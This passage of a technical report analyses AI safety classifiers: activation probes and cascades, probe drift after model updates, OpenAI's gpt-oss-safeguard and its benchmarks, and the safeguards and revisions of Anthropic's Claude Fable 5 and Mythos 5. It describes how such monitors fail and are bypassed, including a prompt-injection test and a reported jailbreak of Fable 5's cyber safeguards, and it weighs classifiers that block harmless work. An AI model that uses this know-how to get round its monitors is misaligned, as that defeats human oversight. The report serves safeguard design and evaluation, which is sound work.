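W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Averaging over neighboring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many. The second stage therefore accounts for almost all the remaining computation. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives a total of about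 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43, and the paper reports the same eightfold reduction.

The probe also affects the final decision on escalated exchanges, where the system combines the two raw scores (before σ), weighting the probe 0.55 and the external classifier 0.45. In tests on attacks, combining a probe with an external classifier did better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two external classifiers. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The second stage can correct many of these errors, though the probe still has the larger weight in the final score.

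When the constitution changes, the developer has to retrain the probe as well as the external classifier. This takes relatively little data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used about a quarter of the training examples and found that more did not help.

Retraining the main model, however, changes its activations, which the probe's weights were fitted to. If the developer retrains the model to respond better to people who mention self-harm, the probe's scores for biology questions may change, even though nobody has touched the biology constitution or the external classifier. Keeping the rule out of the main model's weights therefore lets the developer change the rule without affecting the model, but it doesn't protect the probe from changes to the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) indicates that other companies also work on probes, so the problem is not specific to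 Anthropic.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random example it should flag above a random example it should not. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1% to 3% of cases. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least. Duan notes that text classifiers are easier to reuse when the model changes.

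A probe that still ranks prompts well can need a new threshold when its underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with other public versions. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks prompts, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so a developer who monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

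These probes worked alone, while Anthropic's system has a second stage that would offset part of such a shift. But if escalations doubled, the safeguard would use nearly twice as much compute, and if they fell, harmful exchanges could bypass the second stage.

Repairing the probes takes fairly little work. In a follow-up test, Duan found that a simple mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, fitted without new labels, repaired all 111 damaged probes, though recovering half of the lost AUC was enough to count as a repair, which is a low bar. Shire and Kim tried two mappings, one of which left the false-positive rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 every time. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts was more reliable, and it brought the rate back to its target in their first group of nine tests. After each update to the main model, a developer should check the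 probe's ranking, retrain or realign it if necessary, and reset the thresholds for escalation and for the final score. The external classifier can keep its weights but, like any output check, needs retesting.

### Rare harm and long sessions

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. The difference is small if harmful requests are very rare. Suppose that 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, an invented rate. At 0.05%, the system flags 500 exchanges. Even if it catches all 10 harmful ones,

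share of flags that are false = (500 − 10) / 500 = 98%

If the classifier catches only five harmful exchanges, 99% of the exchanges it flags are harmless. It still wrongly flags only 490 of the 999,990 harmless exchanges. But a flag alone is weak evidence against a user, and a company that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after a flag. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The system only marks conversations for further investigation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic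 explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. If it blocked them instead, it would stop about 10,000 harmless conversations in a million. The assessments have also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. But they come from the main model, so retraining it could change them.

A low rate per exchange can also add up over a long session. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a flag and the chances are independent, the share of 100-exchange sessions with at least one flag is

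1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 4.9%

Over 1,000 exchanges, which a program that calls the model repeatedly could reach in one task, the share is 39%.

Flags are probably not independent. An exchange classifier considers the earlier conversation, so a document that triggers it once may trigger it again, and some subjects trigger it far more than others. The same number of flags would then be concentrated in fewer sessions, and the affected users would have many. If each of a chemist's exchanges had a 1% chance of a flag, again an invented rate, the formula would give a 63% chance of at least one interruption in a session of 100 exchanges.

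## gpt-oss-safeguard: a classifier that reads the policy at every call

Anthropic needed several weeks to loosen its biology rule because the classifier had to learn the new constitution from examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released two classifiers that skip this step, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a written policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples instead of reading it.

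OpenAI made both gpt-oss-safeguard models by fine-tuning its open gpt-oss models. They handle only text, and anyone may download and modify them. They are the open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by having it label content under a policy and rewarding it when its judgment matched that of human experts. Llama Guard also receives its categories with each request, but it gives its verdict in the first word, while gpt-oss-safeguard first writes out its reasoning, which the developer can read.

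### Editing one sentence of a biology policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and borderline examples. Here is an invented biology policy in that form.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Return 1 if the content violates this policy and 0 if it does not. |
| Definition | A pathogen is a virus or bacterium that can cause serious disease in people. |
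| Violates (1) | Content about growing, altering or spreading a pathogen. |
| Safe (0) | Content about symptoms, treatment, prevention or the history of disease. |
| Examples | "How long is measles contagious?" 0. "Help me make bird flu spread between people." 1. |

The developer sends this text and the student's question about why some vaccine makers grow live virus. The question is about prevention, which the policy allows, but also about growing a virus, which the policy forbids, so the classifier could reasonably return 1.

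The developer now changes the "Violates" sentence to "Content that gives or asks for instructions for growing, altering or spreading a pathogen." The student asks for a reason, not instructions, so the correct label is 0. A dryly worded request for help making a pathogen spread more easily still violates the policy. No threshold could separate these two messages in the ShieldGemma example, but here the developer has written the difference into the policy.

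The edit doesn't change the weights of the classifier or the main model. It takes effect with the next request, and the developer can undo it by restoring the old sentence. An edit can loosen the rule as easily as tighten it, but a looser rule has no effect on requests that the main model refuses.

Wording matters more than it would in a document for people. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Examples in a policy can mark fine boundaries. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but not the same question with "to try the challenge" added. The classifier can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 works best. A biology policy with all the distinctions virologists would want may not fit in 600 tokens.

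A developer can put policies for biology, hacking and self-harm in one prompt, but OpenAI found that each added policy causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. As with Llama Guard, separate calls prevent text about one category from affecting verdicts on another. However, *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026), the paper on moderation by stored cases described earlier, points out that a model that generates its judgment can label identical content differently under an identical prompt. A developer checking whether an edit to the biology policy changed self-harm verdicts should therefore run each prompt several times.

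### How well it classifies

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. The first, an internal test, gave the classifier several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for every policy were right. The other two used public datasets. One was ToxicChat, and the other was the moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, which was also used to test Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

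| Model | All policies right, internal test | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

OpenAI calls it especially surprising that the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, given their small size, outscored gpt-5-thinking, then one of its main reasoning models, on the internal test. The smaller model led by only 0.4 points, and both scored below gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat.

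The internal scores look low partly because the test is strict. If a classifier is right on each policy with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n policies right with probability

pⁿ

OpenAI doesn't give n. With five policies, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each, and with ten policies to about 93%.

The comparison with the original gpt-oss models is more informative. Training them to apply policies raised the internal score by 11.5 to 13.8 points but the public scores by only 2.5 to 4.2, probably because a classifier can do well on the public sets without relying much on the policy, as the first Llama Guard did. The internal test is probably the better measure of policy-following, but nobody else can check it because OpenAI has not published its content or policies.

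### What it costs to keep the rule in text

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform.

Lu and colleagues provide independent evidence for the first limit. At Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company where they work, moderators labelled 50,000 posts for the risk of stirring up hostility between men and women. A policy revision then changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts. A general model that received the policy in its prompt had average precision and recall of about 50% before the revision and 46% after it. A fine-tuned version of the model fell much further, from about 77% to 65%, but still beat the prompted one. In this test, putting the policy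 in the prompt made the system less sensitive to the revision but did not make it accurate. The score for the case library, for which moderators had supplied new labels, fell only from about 84% to 83%. The researchers were testing their own method, and the prompted model was not a specialized classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI deals with the second limit by running Safety Reasoner on only part of the traffic. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first flag any content that might involve the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they flag. This is a cascade like Anthropic's, except that the second stage uses a written policy that can be edited. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

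With this arrangement, only some rule changes avoid retraining, because the small classifiers' weights determine what counts as biology. If the developer loosens the biology policy, the second stage applies the new text to content that it already receives. But if the developer extends the policy to crop diseases and the first stage doesn't recognize questions about crops as biology, the second stage won't receive those questions until someone retrains the first. Loosening is therefore easier, which suits the developer with the biology task. OpenAI also works in this direction, often starting a new model with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks.

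Sending the policy as text also leaves it open to attack, as with Llama Guard. In one of OpenAI's chat tests, a user message tries to make the model write "access granted" although the system message forbids it. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b resisted 72.8% of these attempts and the 20b version 51.2%, both lower rates than those of the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important because the classifiers are not meant to talk to users. But the content they classify is often a user's message, and it goes in the same part of the prompt as the attacks did. The test didn't measure how often such an attack would change a label.

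### Whether the policy or learned notions of harm decide

A policy edit has no effect if the classifier keeps applying the idea of harm it learned in training. This risk is greatest when a new rule departs from common sense or from the classifier's own categories. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a built-in list of categories and an optional field for redefining them, so an operator's new definition has to override what the model already associates with the category's name. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include language that does not reflect the policy it received.

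*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test on text. Language models wrote its 1,000 conversations in ten subjects, such as fraud, privacy and sexual content, and three policies for each conversation. The first policy has about 16 rules that apply independently. The second adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make one stricter. The third uses a similar structure in a fictional framework with invented terms, so that a classifier cannot rely on what it learned about harm in training. The classifier has to name every violated rule, typically five to seven, and the table shows how often it named exactly the right set.

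| Classifier | Rules supplied | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | all at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | all at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | one at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | one at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | one at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

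The scores in the first column are less bad than they look, because by the formula above, a classifier that is right about 94% of the time on single rules would get all 16 right only about 37% of the time. The large drop in the second column is more serious, but most of it disappears when the researchers supply one rule at a time, along with its relevant exceptions and conditions. So gpt-oss-safeguard-120b can apply an exception but has trouble finding the right one in a policy of nearly 30 rules. For the biology task, this is a reason to use a short policy on one subject, which OpenAI also recommends.

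In the third column, scores stay low even with one rule at a time. A classifier that relies on familiar notions of harm would be expected to score this way, but the low scores don't prove that this one does, because the fictional policies are also longer and require it to learn new vocabulary. A biology edit uses ordinary words and is closer to the case in the second column.

The errors suggest a particular risk in loosening a rule. Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply an exception because one phrase resembles its condition, while missing context that rules the exception out. If an edit exempts vaccine production, a request for help with a dangerous virus might get through because it mentions a vaccine. The developer should include a few such requests among the policy's examples. None of the ten subjects is biology, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

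The results for DynaGuard, a classifier that checks a conversation against rules written by the user, suggest that following instructions in general is not enough to apply safety rules well. DynaGuard helped a second model correct answers that had broken instructions, but it did poorly on Zhang and colleagues' safety rules. They say that many of the rules in DynaGuard's own benchmark concern matters such as never using emojis.

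Training on contradictory policies is a more direct way to make a classifier use the policy text. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 this way. They wrote policies for subjects such as hate speech and self-harm that ranged from very permissive to very strict, then labelled the same content under each one. A classifier that applied one fixed idea of harm would get some of these labels wrong, as it would with the reversed labels in Llama Guard 2's training. They kept only policies clear enough that independent readings agreed with an F1 of at least 0.9.

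On hate speech, with policies and posts held back from training, CoPE scored an F1 of 91%, compared with 80% for ShieldGemma and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, a public hate speech set with one ordinary definition, the three scored 84%, 82% and 83% respectively. CoPE's lead shrank to one or two points when the policy no longer varied, as one would expect if CoPE uses the policy and the other two mostly apply what they learned in training. Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, which develops CoPE, and they wrote the policies used in the first test.

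### The same image under different policies

Changing the policy while keeping the content fixed tests whether a classifier follows the policy or only recognizes harm in general. The clearest tests of this kind use images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight sets of policies. A medical policy, for example, might allow nudity that a family-safety policy blocks. All but three of the images are allowed under some policies and blocked under others.

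Their Policy Shift Score uses pairs of cases with the same image and opposite correct labels. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it is right both times:

score for one image and category = pairs with both labels right / all pairs

They average this over the whole set. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both halves of a pair, so it always gets one wrong and scores 0%. Tossing a coin for each answer would score about 25%.

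| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1% | 4.5% | 0.13 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% | 2.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 48.1% | 18.6% | 0.12 s |
| The same, with reasoning | 52.4% | 29.8% | 13.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

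The first three models are specialized safety classifiers, and all score far below random guessing, so they must be giving the same verdict under both policies nearly every time. GuardReasoner does this even though it writes out its reasoning and has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown this.

Piao and colleagues used a similar design with 62 pairs of images and five policies. None of the images violate the most permissive policy, while 59% violate the strictest, including one of a couple embracing. When Song and colleagues ran several models on this test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, scored 48.7%, while the safety classifiers Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 scored 30.1% and 27.5%. Specialized safety training seems to have made these classifiers less responsive to a new policy. Anthropic's researchers suspected a similar effect when the constitutional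 classifiers they trained from a safety-trained model performed worse.

Training can also make a classifier more responsive to the policy it is given. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on matched cases in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it, with a penalty whenever the blocking policy didn't produce a clearly higher score. Without this penalty, its F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. On policies unlike those in its training, its Policy Shift Score was still 70.4%. PolicyShiftGuard gives its label without reasoning, and a version trained to reason did worse. Reasoning did help Qwen3.5, which wasn't trained on the matched cases, so reasoning may partly substitute for that training.

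These figures are weak evidence of how often gpt-oss-safeguard would follow an edited text policy, because the test didn't include that model and used images, which a model has to recognize before it can apply any rule. The test's method is more useful here. Neither OpenAI nor Zhang and colleagues report a score for matched pairs, but a developer could compute one for the biology edit by collecting questions whose correct label changes with the edit and running each under both versions of the policy.

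The developer should include questions whose label ought to stay the same as well as ones whose label ought to change, because stable labels alone are ambiguous. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models increasingly detailed versions of the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The models' decisions to flag a post hardly changed, and when a label changed, it mostly stayed within a related group. The paper takes this as a sign that the models respond sensibly to more detail. They might equally have given the same answers without the detail, and only posts that the added detail should have reclassified could show which explanation is right.

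### How long the user waits

OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as slow but publishes no times for it. Other classifiers give an idea of the range. CoPE, which outputs a single token, takes less than 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-center processor. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that real-time filtering requires less than 100 milliseconds, which CoPE may not meet. For a classifier that accepts new categories in its prompt, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) give about 300 milliseconds per image in one part of *SAFEVISION* and under 100 in another. In the table above, the reasoning models took 2 to 13 seconds, excluding the commercial ones, whose times also depend on the provider's servers.

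Most of the delay therefore comes from the reasoning, not from supplying a policy. PolicyShiftGuard usually finishes within five tokens. Some systems let the operator choose how much reasoning to use. *SingGuard* has a fast and a slow mode, and gpt-oss-safeguard has three levels of reasoning effort. Less effort probably reduces performance only slightly when the policy is simple. Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's effort from the lowest setting they tried to the highest. It gained little on independent rules, but its average matching score rose by 5.5 points with exceptions and 14.5 with fictional frameworks.

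The user notices more or less of the delay depending on when the check runs. Suppose the main model produces its first token after 0.5 seconds and then 50 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer takes 8.5 seconds. The table compares a fast check of 0.2 seconds with a reasoning check of 3 seconds. The times are invented but within the measured range.

| When the check runs | First words appear, fast check | First words appear, reasoning check | Forbidden text the user may see before a flag |
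|---|---|---|---|
| On the question, before the model starts | 0.7 s | 3.5 s | none |
| On the question, in parallel, holding back the answer | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | none |
| On every 50 tokens of the answer, holding them back | 1.7 s | 4.5 s | none |
| On every 50 tokens, showing them at once | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | up to 60 or 200 tokens |
| On the whole answer, after showing it | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | all 400 tokens |

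When the question check runs in parallel with the main model, the fast check adds no delay because it finishes before the main model has anything to show. Running in parallel removes only half a second of the reasoning check's delay, and if that check flags the question, the main model has already written 125 tokens that go unused. Neither arrangement catches a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question. To catch that, the system has to check the answer itself.

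Checking the answer in pieces means waiting for each piece as well as for its check. The first 50 tokens are ready after 1.5 seconds, so with a fast check they appear after 1.7. If the system shows text immediately, a violation at the start of a piece stays visible until the piece is complete and the check has finished, which at 50 tokens a second is

50 × (1 + 0.2) = 60 tokens with the fast check

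50 × (1 + 3) = 200 tokens with the reasoning check

The reasoning check also needs more computing power here because it has to run eight times for one answer. A new piece of the answer arrives every second, so three runs are under way at once. Classifiers that score each token as it appears, such as Anthropic's output classifier and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, avoid these repeated runs, but their rules are in their weights.

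A check that runs after the answer has appeared adds no delay, and OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner this way in some circumstances. In the example, the reasoning check returns its verdict after 11.5 seconds, 3 seconds after the user has the complete answer. The operator can still remove the answer or restrict the account. That may be enough for spam or insults, but a user who received instructions for making a weapon may already have copied them.

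A small classifier in front of the reasoning model shortens the average wait. If the fast check runs on every question and sends 5% of them to the reasoning check,

average delay = 0.2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.35 seconds

But in OpenAI's arrangement the first stage selects by subject and is meant to catch everything in that subject, so nearly all biology questions would go to the second stage. If the system holds back its answer until the checks finish, the student with the vaccine question waits 3.2 seconds, while someone asking about poetry waits 0.2 seconds.

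## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one set of weights under different category rules

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that run on one new language model. They have "the same underlying model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5, which has classifiers that restrict it in a few subjects. Mythos 5 lacks some of those restrictions, and only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use it.

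This launch is the closest thing to a public test of whether a developer can change the rule for one category without changing the main model. The retraining experiments described earlier used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while this model was the most capable Anthropic had trained. But Anthropic did not design the launch as an experiment and has published only some of the measurements a test would need.

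### What the classifiers restrict

At launch, Anthropic described new classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. The system card adds a fourth, for work on building frontier language models. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

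Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier broad. It had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it kept those in place, but it no longer trusted them to be enough. In one test, the new model did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a gene-therapy virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a request for that help might look like ordinary drug research.

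The cybersecurity safeguard has the two stages described earlier, a probe on the main model's activations and a separate classifier that reviews what the probe flags. Its effect is clear on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. With the classifiers off and a prompt to keep trying, the model reached an average of 10.75 of 16 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model often did a good deal of work first.

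For a public jailbreaking competition, Anthropic applied a similar set of safeguards to Opus 4.8. It kept the second-stage classifier but trained a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations, using the same data. This fits the earlier evidence that a text classifier can carry over to another main model more easily than a probe.

### Access by subject

The restrictions are in separate classifiers, so Anthropic can lift them one subject at a time. The table shows the arrangements it announced at launch.

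| Who gets access | Cybersecurity classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The public (Fable 5) | on | on |
| Partners that defend critical software (Mythos 5) | off | apparently on |
| Selected biology researchers (planned) | on | off |

The entry "apparently on" is an inference, since Anthropic mentions lifting only the cyber safeguards for these partners.

The last row matters most for the developer with the biology task. Researchers in that program would get the same model with looser rules on biology and the usual rules on hacking. If both rules were trained into the weights, Anthropic would have to train a separate model for each row and check that loosening the biology rules had not also loosened the hacking rules. With classifiers, it can use one model for every row and change which checks run for each customer.

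Granting access by subject also lets Anthropic first check who is asking, which a text classifier can't do even with retraining. A request to break into a company's network can come from a criminal or from a security firm the company hired, and the wording may be identical.

### Four classes of cybersecurity request

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the distinctions that it trains the cyber classifiers to make. There are four classes.

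| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, self-spreading malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, testing the security of industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
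| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs, teaching, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

The prohibited class includes some things that defenders do regularly, because Anthropic puts an activity there when it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. Some of the distinctions are narrow. For example, debugging malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to see how it works is classified as benign.

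Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow it to find the rest. As other models improve, a vulnerability can move from blocked to allowed without any change to the policy. Anthropic makes the same point about jailbreaks using Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would give an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it. A boundary that shifts this quickly is easier to maintain in a classifier than in a model that takes months to train.

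The list also names activities outside the cyber classifiers' scope: fraud without a technical element, cheating in games and bypassing websites' bot checks. Separate classifiers handle some of these.

### The safety margin

The classifiers also block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. If the boundary sat exactly where harmful requests begin, a small error or clever rewording could let a harmful request through. When the boundary sits among harmless requests instead, an attacker who gets slightly past it usually obtains only something harmless. The drawback is that Fable 5 answers only requests that look clearly safe.

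The margin covers a large share of the low-risk dual-use class and some benign requests. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Because of the safety margin, Fable 5's classifier may be doing what Anthropic trained it to do when it blocks a harmless request to scan a public website. Microsoft's filter, by contrast, made a mistake when it labelled a French instruction about forms of address as sexual, and better training data can correct that kind of error. To reduce the false positives that come from the margin, Anthropic has to accept more risk or build a classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones well enough to need less margin.

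### June: a stricter cyber rule

The first revision tightened a rule. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as a way of prompting that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained an improved classifier and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company announced the new classifier on June 30, 18 days after the government's order, and restored access the next day. Anthropic also spent part of those 18 days reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and it does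 not say how much of the time went into retraining the classifier.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding as benign, so the classifier is keeping users from using Fable 5 for work the policy was never meant to restrict. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead.

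Anthropic does not explain the cause, but it may be the training data. A programmer who asks why a function crashes on a long input is looking for the same kind of flaw that an attacker looks for. Adding many examples of finding flaws under the label "harmful" may therefore make the classifier more likely to flag any search for a flaw. The constitutional method described earlier includes allowed examples to prevent this.

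The tightening may have added little safety. When Anthropic gave the task to its own and other companies' models, every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the bypass reached only into the safety margin. Blocking it preserved that margin and probably helped satisfy the government, but almost everything it denied attackers was available elsewhere.

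### August: a looser biology rule

The second revision is the developer's biology task described earlier. Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The work took "several weeks", and Anthropic announced the result on August 7, 59 days after the launch.

The new rule allows everyday questions about health and education, such as what a laboratory result means or what symptoms might indicate. It also allows more clinical work by doctors and nurses. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use still fall back, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The student who asks why some vaccine makers grow live virus should now get an answer from Fable 5, if the classifier labels the question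 as education rather than virology, but a vaccine researcher's request for how to grow the virus should still fall back.

The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, including those that Anthropic wanted, so it doesn't show how the classifier improved. A retrained classifier may be better at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones, or it may block less of everything, as a higher threshold would. The example below uses invented numbers and starts with 1,000 requests that fell back under the old rule.

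| Type of request | Flagged at launch | Flagged later, with better separation | Flagged later, with only a looser boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 940 | 90 | 110 |
| Dual-use research | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Clearly dangerous | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Both changes reduce fallbacks by 85%. With the first, the classifier still catches everything it should, but with the second, it misses three of the ten dangerous requests it used to catch.

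Anthropic says that the boundary has moved and that the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. It also checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate of missed requests before or after the change. It did publish some evidence of this kind for the cyber classifiers at launch. An automated attacker that could restart whenever the system blocked it completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards. A similar test of the biology classifier before and after August would show how much, if at all, the looser rule reduced safety.

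Anthropic also changed which model answers flagged biology requests. At launch these requests went to Opus 4.8, and by August they went to the newer Opus 5. A researcher whose question still triggers the classifier therefore gets a better answer than in June. This is another way to loosen a rule without retraining anything, and counting fallbacks does not detect it.

### Whether the weights stayed fixed

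Both announcements describe new classifiers, and neither mentions a change to the main model. The product name also stayed the same, so it is reasonable to infer that the weights did too. This is especially likely for June, when 18 days would have left little time to retrain and retest a model of this size. But Anthropic lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among Fable 5's other safeguards, and neither announcement rules out a change to that training.

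If the weights did stay fixed, the revisions cannot have changed the main model's refusals on self-harm, hate speech or any other subject. They could have affected other subjects only through the classifiers. Anthropic presents these as separate systems for separate subjects but doesn't say whether any of them share weights. It reports no figures on other categories for either revision, so their coupling, as measured in this report, is unknown.

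Anthropic reports only one side effect, which affected harmless work bordering on the restricted subject. This is narrower than the spillover between categories that Mushtaq and colleagues found when they retrained main models. The comparison is only suggestive because the two cases differ in many ways, and Anthropic may not have looked for smaller effects elsewhere or may not have published them.

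### Other categories with the classifiers on and off

The system card compares the two models more directly. Anthropic ran many of its safety tests on Mythos 5 without classifiers and on Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback working. The results in the table are for the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator can place before a conversation).

| Test | Mythos 5, classifiers off | Fable 5, classifiers on |
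|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas, handled safely | 97.09% | 96.94% |
| Harmless requests in the same areas, refused | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Disordered eating, risky requests handled safely | 97.88% | 97.88% |
| Election misuse, harmful requests handled safely | 100% | 99.33% |
| Child safety, long conversations handled well | 89% | 88% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations handled well | 54% | 58% |

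Most of the differences are tiny, and wherever Anthropic gives margins of error, the ranges for the two products overlap. The difference in the election result is two answers out of 300. The last row is the least informative because each figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points.

Similar results are expected because the weights are identical. The comparison tests whether the new classifiers interfere with conversations about other subjects, but the fallback to Opus 4.8 hides part of the effect. If the biology classifier wrongly flagged a question about an eating disorder, Opus 4.8 would answer it, and the test would record an answer. Opus 4.8 also handles most of these subjects about as well as Mythos 5 does, so even frequent switching might barely change the scores.

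The row on harmless requests gives some idea of how often this happened. On those prompts, Opus 4.8 refuses 0.35% and the new model 0.03%. If a tenth of the prompts had fallen back, Fable 5's refusal rate should have been about

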